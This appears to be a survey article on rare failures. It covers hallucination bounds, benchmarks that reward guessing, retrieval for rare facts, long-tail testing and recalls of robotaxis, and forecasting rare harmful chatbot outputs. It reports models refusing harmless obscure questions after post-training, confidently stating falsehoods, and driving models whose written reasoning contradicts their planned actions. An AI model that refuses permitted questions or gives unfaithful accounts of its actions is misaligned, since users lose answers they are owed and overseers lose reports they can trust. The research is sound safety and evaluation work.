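- It may accept false statements. Each one it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$. If it accepts a share $a$ of all false statements, these must therefore make up at least a share $a$ of what it generates.
- It may reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up a share $b$ of real text. If the model is *calibrated*, statements below the threshold are as common in its own output as in real text, so they make up a share $b$ of its output too. Very few of them can be true, because there are at most $|V|$ true statements and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest are false.

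Half the test statements are false and half are true, so the model's error rate on the test is $(a+b)/2$. Adding up the false statements from both cases gives

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{test error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at this threshold. A calibrated model that can't tell true statements from false ones must therefore generate false ones.

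Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, meaning that each gives a birthday found nowhere else in the data. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are absent from the training data. For each of these people, the training data doesn't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. If the model rejects every date for them, it rejects 20% of the true statements, which make up half the test. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its test error is 10%, and doubling this gives 20%. A calibrated base model should therefore give a false date for at least about 20% of birthdays.

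The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 1,000 statements include 200 about people who are mentioned only once and 800 about 100 famous people, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two thirds of the 300 people are singletons. The unavoidable errors concern birthdays absent from the training data, so the model may have stored all 200 singleton birthdays correctly.

The exact bound has some correction terms. For $N$ training examples, a singleton rate of $\text{sr}$ and at least $m$ false answers to every question, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

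$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

With $\text{sr} = 20\%$, $m = 364$ and $\delta = 0$, the minimum error rate is 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is almost exact for large training sets.

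The 2024 version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which leaves no bound. The 2024 version does work for facts with far more false alternatives, such as what someone ate for lunch, where and why.

### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, but real data contains some, which should only add to a model's false statements. It also assumes that questions come in the same proportions as the training statements. Users who ask mostly about famous people should see fewer false dates than the bound implies, and users who ask about obscure people should see more.

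Calibration is the most important assumption. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probabilities to real text. If statements above the threshold were more common in the model's output than in real text, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions. A well-trained base model should therefore have a small $\delta$. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

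The argument does not explain false statements about facts that appear many times. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model must also store many other kinds of information.

A model that isn't calibrated can still have the same problem. In May 2026, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed this within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Suppose that at most $K$ statements are true and that $|U|$ statements are absent from the training data. Then, with a probability of at least 95%,

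$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\geq\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{20K}{|U|}\right).$$

If $K/|U|$ is 1 in 10,000 and 10% of a model's output is new, at least 9.98% of its output is false. The formula does not depend on calibration or the amount of training data, so more data helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements.

This result depends on every unseen statement being equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can correctly work out a sum it hasn't seen. Das and Srivastava also tested very simple language models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the rate of false output closely followed the innovation rate. But output counted as false if it didn't read like a review, so the test provides little evidence about facts.

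### Abstaining, and why tests discourage it

A model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never states a falsehood, but it doesn't imitate ordinary text, so it isn't calibrated and the bound doesn't apply. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Developers could teach a model to abstain during *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product.

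Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a scale, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains a falsehood. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the others and about 68 if it guesses.

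Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$.

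For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Answering with 80% confidence gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, while answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6. Under this rule, the model that guesses on all 40 questions scores about $60 + 8 - 32 \times 3 = -28$, and the one that abstains scores 60.

The arithmetic shows that most tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in finished models comes from this. Measuring that would require training the same model under both rules, which the paper doesn't do. Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Badhe and colleagues describe models that learn to hedge on or refuse obscure questions, even harmless ones, because a wrong answer might count against them.

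### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The original version has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote them from academic and industry sources. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were wrong more often than they were right. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy.

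The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

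The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 point, so guessing pays only above 50% confidence. From the published scores, one can work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions for Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at the time:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
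|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |

These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Claude Fable 5.1 gave 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The last column is calculated with a penalty of 3 that nobody told the models about, and they might have abstained more often if they had been told.

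A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%. A model that never answered would score 0%. The rate also doesn't count lucky guesses, because they are scored as right answers. Artificial Analysis reports results by field, not by how rare each fact is, so the test doesn't show whether models guess more on rare facts than on common ones.

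### Looking up rare facts

A model doesn't need to have stored a fact if it can look it up. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages in a collection such as Wikipedia and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. This can supply facts that appeared once in the model's training data but weren't stored, as well as facts about events after that data ends. But the search program has to find the right passage, which can also be harder for rare subjects.

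An older search method, BM25, matches the words of the question with the words of each passage and gives rare words more weight, so an unusual name is a strong clue. *Dense retrieval* instead compares a vector for the question with a vector for each passage, so it can match a question with a passage that uses different words. However, the networks that produce the vectors also learned from long-tailed data, so they often represent rare names poorly. When asked where John XIX was born, one dense retriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch because it matched the common word "John" but missed the numeral.

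Zhang and colleagues measured how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question:

| Search method | Rarest subjects | Middle group | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (dense, larger) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
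| RPDR or BM25, chosen for each question | 79.1% | 78.7% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed was far better than BM25 on the most frequent subjects but worse on the rarest. Its lead over Contriever also fell, from 10 points on the most frequent subjects to 3 on the rarest.

Zhang and colleagues' method, RPDR, trains the retriever Contriever further on questions that a program generates from a database of facts about unpopular subjects. A second network tries to reconstruct each question and answer from their vectors, and RPDR keeps only the examples for which the reconstruction succeeds. The idea is that a retriever can learn a name more easily if the name's vector already preserves its spelling. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples raised the score on the rarest subjects from 52.3% to 66.8%, and choosing them by reconstruction instead added another 7.7 points.

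The filter also leaves out the names that the retriever represents worst. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 failures and found that 72% involved names with unusual spellings or characters. BM25 handles these names better because it only has to match the letters, which is why choosing between the two methods for each question helps. Another 24% came from ambiguous questions, such as who created "Finale", the title of both a song and an album.

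A model can still answer wrongly when a search finds a passage containing the answer. RPDR's passages raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about the rarest subjects from 22.7% without search to 41.4%, but the top ten passages included one with the answer for 74.5% of these questions. Some of this gap comes from marking that required the exact expected wording, and a newer model would probably make better use of the passages. Poor search results can also cause errors on questions a model would otherwise answer correctly. BM25's passages lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the most frequent subjects from 50.3% to 42.6%.

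Retrieval can't supply a birthday that isn't in any document in the collection. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also doesn't change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers still rewards the model for making up a date.

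## Testing on rare cases, with driverless cars as the example

Suppose a situation makes up 0.03% of driving, and a developer tests a driverless car's software on 10,000 random clips of traffic. About three clips will show the situation, and there is a 5% chance that none will. The situation still matters in use, because a fleet that drives two million miles a week will drive about 600 miles a week in that situation.

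### The rule of three

With so few cases, even a perfect score proves little. If software fails in a share $p$ of cases and the cases are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

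Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a category has 30 test cases and the software passes them all, it may still fail up to about 10% of the time:

| Cases passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Random clips needed to find that many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 million |

In the last column, the situation is assumed to appear in 0.03% of clips. Playing 10 million 20-second clips would take more than six years.

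A single failure among 30 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%. Thirty cases are also too few to compare systems reliably. If two systems both fail 15% of the time and each is tested on a separate set of 30 cases, their results will differ by three or more failures over a third of the time. Class-balanced accuracy gives a rare category more weight but does not reduce this noise.

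The rule also assumes independent cases, and failures in a fleet often come in clusters because every car runs the same software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes two such clusters. On one day in May 2026, seven robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A month earlier, five similar events happened in Phoenix on one day. Seven cars at the same roadworks are closer to one test case than to seven, whether they all fail or all succeed.

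### Searching driving records for rare cases

Since random sampling is so inefficient, developers search their driving records for rare situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo did this for a public dataset of 4,021 clips. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, so the total is about 22 hours (the paper says 12). The clips fall into 11 categories:

- construction zones
- intersections
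- pedestrians
- cyclists
- vehicles cutting in
- debris, animals and damaged or flooded roads
- special vehicles, such as ambulances
- manoeuvres on multi-lane roads
- manoeuvres on single-lane roads
- "spotlight" cases
- others

Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in its recordings, so simple rules could find examples for most categories, such as by looking for a cyclist losing control nearby. For the spotlight cases, Google's Gemini model searched the database for particular unusual objects.

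In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, which leaves roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The paper uses this 0.03% as its figure for how rare its situations are, and it covers all 11 categories together. If the categories were equally common, each would make up less than 0.003% of driving. The figure may be too low, because the reviewers looked only at what the search had selected and would have missed any strange event that matched no rule.

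The test set has 1,505 clips, an average of about 137 per category. A system that passed all 137 clips in a category could still have a failure rate as high as about 2% there. The clips are unevenly spread, so this limit is higher for the smaller categories.

### Scoring a path that nobody drove

A common measure of planned driving is the average distance between the path a model proposes and the path the recorded car took. It works badly in emergencies, where braking and swerving may both be reasonable. Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to pick three possible five-second paths for each critical moment and score them from 0 to 10. Raters took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path had to be acceptable.

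A model's path earns the full score $s$ of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At normal speeds, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond those limits, the score shrinks quickly:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)},$$

where $r$ is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the limit, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. The model gets the best result from the three paths, averaged over the two times. Suppose it follows a path rated 10 but is 2.25 metres to one side after five seconds. Then $r = 2.25/1.8 = 1.25$, and the score at that point is $10 \times 0.1^{0.25} = 5.6$. With a full 10 at three seconds, the final score is 7.8.

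No final score can fall below 4, even if the model turns right where all three rated paths turn left. This makes the average hard to interpret. An average of 8 could come from a model that scores 8 on every clip, or from a much more dangerous one that scores 10 on two thirds of them and 4 on the rest.

The six submitted systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best, Poutine, used the raters' score as its reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, which also builds on the language model Qwen2.5, used distance from the recorded path and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of reward. That is plausible, but the two systems also trained on different data, and a system trained to maximise a score will tend to do well on it whether or not it drives better.

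### Three definitions of "rare"

Two datasets from 2026 use other rules for choosing their clips. The first, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *nuReasoning*, contains 20,000 clips from the robotaxi company Motional. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of each candidate from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored 5 or more, confirming 82% of them. An odd sight counted only if it made the car brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise behave differently.

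The second is KITScenes LongTail, which Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They recorded 1,000 clips in south-west Germany, some of which show accidents, road closures or bad weather. For other categories, they sorted the conditions in an older dataset, nuScenes, from most to least common and counted those beyond the first 80% of the data as long-tailed. About 88% of nuScenes was recorded by day, so all night driving counts as long-tailed.

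| | WOD-E2E | nuReasoning | KITScenes LongTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 4,021 of 20 seconds | 20,000 of 20 seconds | 1,000 of 9 seconds |
| Test clips | 1,505 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Main rule for "rare" | Matches a search rule and a person agrees | Difficult, and changes how the car drives | Outside the commonest 80% of an older dataset, or specially selected |
| Failure rate still plausible after a perfect score | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.75% |

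By these definitions, night driving, at about 12% of nuScenes, is 400 times as common as everything in WOD-E2E combined. A random sample of 10,000 clips would contain about 1,200 night scenes, enough to test night driving well without searching for more. Readers can therefore learn little from a good result on a "long-tail" benchmark about events as rare as those in WOD-E2E unless they know how the benchmark defines the term.

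The rule in nuReasoning usefully excludes things that look strange but don't affect driving. However, it would also exclude a clip in which the recorded driver failed to notice a hazard and carried on at the same speed, which might be exactly the kind of case a test needs.

The definition also affects which system looks best. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, scored 4.69 out of 10 on KITScenes LongTail, ahead of an older system, UniAD, at 3.29 and AutoVLA at 3.13. None of the three had trained on that dataset. On nuReasoning the order was reversed: AutoVLA scored 59.1 out of 100, UniAD 55.7 and Alpamayo 1.5 50.5. This is probably because UniAD and AutoVLA, unlike Alpamayo 1.5, had trained on other nuReasoning clips, which made situations that are rare on the road familiar to them.

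Huang and colleagues also measured how well ordinary driving data prepares a model for rare cases. Their own model scored 65.0 on nuReasoning after training on its clips, but only 52.6 after training on NAVSIM, a collection of more ordinary driving. Rarity probably doesn't explain all of this 12-point gap, because each dataset has its own cameras and scoring method, and the reverse experiment also produced a gap. On NAVSIM's own test, the version trained on nuReasoning scored 72.7, compared with 82.0 for the version trained on NAVSIM.

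### What the models said and what they did

Many recent driving models describe their next actions in words before taking them, which is meant to help them handle unfamiliar situations. Wagner and colleagues checked whether the description matched the planned path. For the ten models they tested, the description and the path disagreed on at least one action in 50% to 97% of the clips. For example, a model might write that the lane ahead was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, but then plan to drive straight on at the same speed.

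They then passed the stated actions to a simple model of how a car moves and scored the resulting path. This improved the results of eight of the ten models, all except Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, which already had the highest scores. They also tested four models without the written reasoning, and the scores changed only slightly, so the reasoning evidently had little influence on the driving.

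So most of these models fail on rare cases partly because they struggle to turn a sensible decision into a path. The scores need careful reading, however, because the expert driver's own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when Wagner and colleagues put them through the same simple car model. The best planner's 5.06 is much closer to the expert's score than to a perfect one.

### Measuring rarity by counting words

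Instead of sorting clips into rare and common, a developer can give each one a rarity score. Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues (2026), in *TaCarla*, do this for driving in a simulator called CARLA. A program writes a short description of each scene, and the score depends on how unusual the words are. For a description $W$ with $|W|$ words, in a collection of $N$ descriptions,

$$\text{rarity}(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \log\frac{1+N}{1+N_w},$$

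where $N_w$ is the number of descriptions that contain the word $w$. A final step rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

A word that appears in every description contributes nothing. If there are a million descriptions and "ambulance" appears in a thousand of them, it contributes $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. In a ten-word description whose other words appear in every description, the score before rescaling is 0.69. If the program used ten more such words for the same scene, the score would halve, although the scene would be no more common.

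A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each word separately. A scene described by common words that had never occurred together would get a low score, so the measure can't find unseen combinations. Scoring pairs of words by their pointwise mutual information could help.

The score also applies only to the collection it comes from. TaCarla has 268 scenarios in which the car must yield to an emergency vehicle and 28 in which it must leave a highway, though leaving a highway is surely far more common on real roads.

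### Simulating events that no car has recorded

Searching can find only what a car has already recorded. The three benchmarks are also limited because they compare a planned path with a recording, in which the other road users do the same thing whatever the model decides. If the model brakes too late, the benchmark can lower its score but can't show whether the car would recover. Testing recovery requires a simulator that responds to the car's actions. Xu and colleagues chose not to use one because simulating realistic camera images was too expensive.

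Generative models can make such images. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars take with lasers. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road or the traffic, or make the car act differently than it did in a recording. Waymo's examples include an elephant in the road and a tornado.

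A failure in such a scene gives engineers something specific to investigate, provided the scene is realistic. Success is harder to interpret. If the software handles 1,000 generated tornadoes, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3% for tornadoes that this generator produces. Real tornadoes may look or behave differently, and there may be few recordings to check against, which is why testers simulate them. The generator has presumably learned less about events that are rare in its training data, so its errors may be largest where testers depend on it most.

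Simulation also can't show how often an event happens, so it can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate without evidence from the road. A person or program must choose what to simulate. Developers can test for a rare obstacle, such as an elephant, if they think of it. But Waymo has also had to recall its software over faults involving school buses and traffic cones, which are familiar enough to think of without a program that generates scenarios.

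Another approach is to simulate real events filmed from other people's cars. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashboard-camera videos of roadworks in 17 US cities into 4,244 three-dimensional scenes. They checked each scene by making the simulated car repeat the human driver's actions. Because all the drivers had got through without an incident, a low score for the repeat suggested an error in the reconstruction. Just over half of the scenes (2,201) passed.

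They then ran several planning programs that had trained on ordinary driving. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and in these runs the other vehicles kept to their recorded movements:

| Planner | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety check | Both | 57.5 |

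The simulator told each planner exactly where every object was, so errors in detecting objects can't explain the low scores. The planners often failed to change lanes where the cones required it. Some had learned to follow the centre of a lane, which works on ordinary roads but seems to have made these lane changes harder. Rules written for normal traffic worked better at roadworks than learned behaviour did, but even the best planner did poorly. The scores may not hold for all roadworks, because the check for bad reconstructions could also have removed unusual layouts.

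### The school-bus recall

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while children were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites only that incident. But Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were driving about two million more each week, so NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been others.

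CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 cases since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's knew of six.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The fault involved a familiar type of vehicle and an existing feature, and it appeared only when that feature was combined with the new prediction method.

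This limits what past mileage can prove. If 100 million miles had passed without such an event, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 per 100 million miles, but only for the software that drove those miles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, or more than 80 per 100 million. The violation rate would be higher still, since not every violation leads to a citation.

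The fault still looks rare per mile. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be a more useful measure, but calculating it requires knowing how many stopped buses they encountered. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, though the filing doesn't include that rate.

All the cars had received a correction by 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. There had been no collisions. But Austin's twentieth case came after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, and the NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents there from January 2026.

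In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal query into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after the correction was complete. Waymo replied that its cars' behaviour had improved significantly and that it had received no citations since March.

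Both statements can be accurate. At the autumn 2025 rate, there would have been dozens of citations in the school weeks since March, so having none is good evidence of improvement, provided that the police and schools were watching as closely as before. It is weaker evidence that the November correction worked, because citations continued for months afterwards. Later updates may have caused the improvement.

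### Floods, smoke and the meaning of "edge case"

Two other recalls involved rarer conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and identified it as possibly impassable, but only slowed down. It would have passed a test of detection alone. Waymo first responded by keeping all 3,791 affected vehicles away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes the fleet less likely to encounter such flooding but doesn't improve how the software handles it.

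The other case concerned Zoox, a robotaxi company with 105 affected vehicles. On 20 June 2026, one of its cars, also empty, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says this was the only such event it had experienced.

In July, Jonathan Morrison, the administrator of the regulator NHTSA, wrote to robotaxi companies about cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Stumpf, in *Public Trust Is Earned*, quotes him as writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases".

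Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly the category is defined. A small fleet may well encounter heavy smoke at a fire without cones only once, while a regulator that receives reports from every fleet will see many emergency scenes. Almost any failure is the first of its kind if it is described in enough detail, so a company that classifies incidents narrowly can report a long series of unique events and overlook the pattern that connects them. The broad category is the better starting point for safety testing, because a city has emergencies every day and the car has to respond safely whether the warning comes from a cone, a flare or smoke.

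### A good average with bad exceptions

Waymo's robotaxis have a strong overall safety record. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). Waymo's own figures, reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), are 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. The NPR article adds that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

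These figures are compatible with serious weaknesses in rare situations, because such situations make up so little of the total. Take a million miles of driving, of which 0.03%, or 300 miles, involve a rare situation. Suppose that the driverless car crashes about a third as often as a human in ordinary driving but ten times as often in the rare situation. With invented crash rates, the expected numbers of crashes might be:

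| | Ordinary driving | Rare situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| Driverless cars | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

The driverless cars have 59% fewer crashes overall than the human drivers. Replacing the human drivers would prevent many injuries but make one kind of crash ten times as common.

Crash counts also leave out faults that cause no collisions. The school-bus fault caused none, so it did not worsen the crash record. The same is true of a car that delays an ambulance, even if the delay harms the patient.

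NHTSA is developing the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The Streetsblog article proposes that they cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Manufacturers would have to identify the conditions in which normal driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or other people's safety, then demonstrate what their cars do in each. The rule of three would apply to these demonstrations too, so 30 successful encounters with an ambulance would not rule out a failure rate as high as 10%. But testers can stage the encounter 300 times on a track, varying it each time, without waiting for real emergencies.

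## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give this example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Most real tests are far smaller, with hundreds or thousands of queries. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on a million prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

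Testers can estimate how often rare failures occur by measuring how close a model comes to failing and extrapolating. They can also make failures more common in the test and then correct the estimate for that change, or base the estimate on the numbers inside the model.

### Elicitation probability

A language model usually samples its answers, so a query can get a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one. The elicitation probability of a query $x$, for a given behaviour, is

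$$p(x) = \Pr[\text{a sampled answer to } x \text{ shows the behaviour}].$$

Two queries may both get safe answers in a test, but a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 is 100 times more likely to produce an unsafe answer on each attempt than one with a probability of 0.0001.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When the models chose the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes may explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests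 even if every answer were harmless.

If $n$ queries get one answer each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

For 30,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 each, this is 95%, although no single query is likely to fail.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a test to forecast the highest in use. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that one query in $n$ reaches:

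$$\Pr[p(x) \geq Q(n)] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

$Q(100)$ is then the threshold for the top 1% of queries and $Q(1{,}000)$ the threshold for the top 0.1%. The worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability near $Q(100{,}000)$, but a test of 1,000 queries is too small to measure that value.

Suppose that the test gives $Q(100) = 0.001$ and $Q(1{,}000) = 0.01$. Continuing the tenfold growth would give 0.1 for 10,000 queries, 1 for 100,000 and an impossible 10 for a million. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate $-\log p$, which stays positive for every probability below 1. In this example, it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries:

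| Queries | $-\ln Q$ | $Q$ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 | Forecast |

The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many draws follows one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They give each query the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a higher score, a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$ has

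$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

for large $\psi$. The logarithm of $S$ is therefore close to a straight line, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test.

To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

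| Forecast | Gumbel | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure (tests of 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, these errors amount to factors of about 50 and 250. The Gumbel forecast was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method's error fell from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

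The forecasts varied widely in accuracy, which the average error does not show. Jones and colleagues report that the Gumbel forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact answer, which takes little computation but doesn't count answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the forecast probability was also off by 0.17 on average, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

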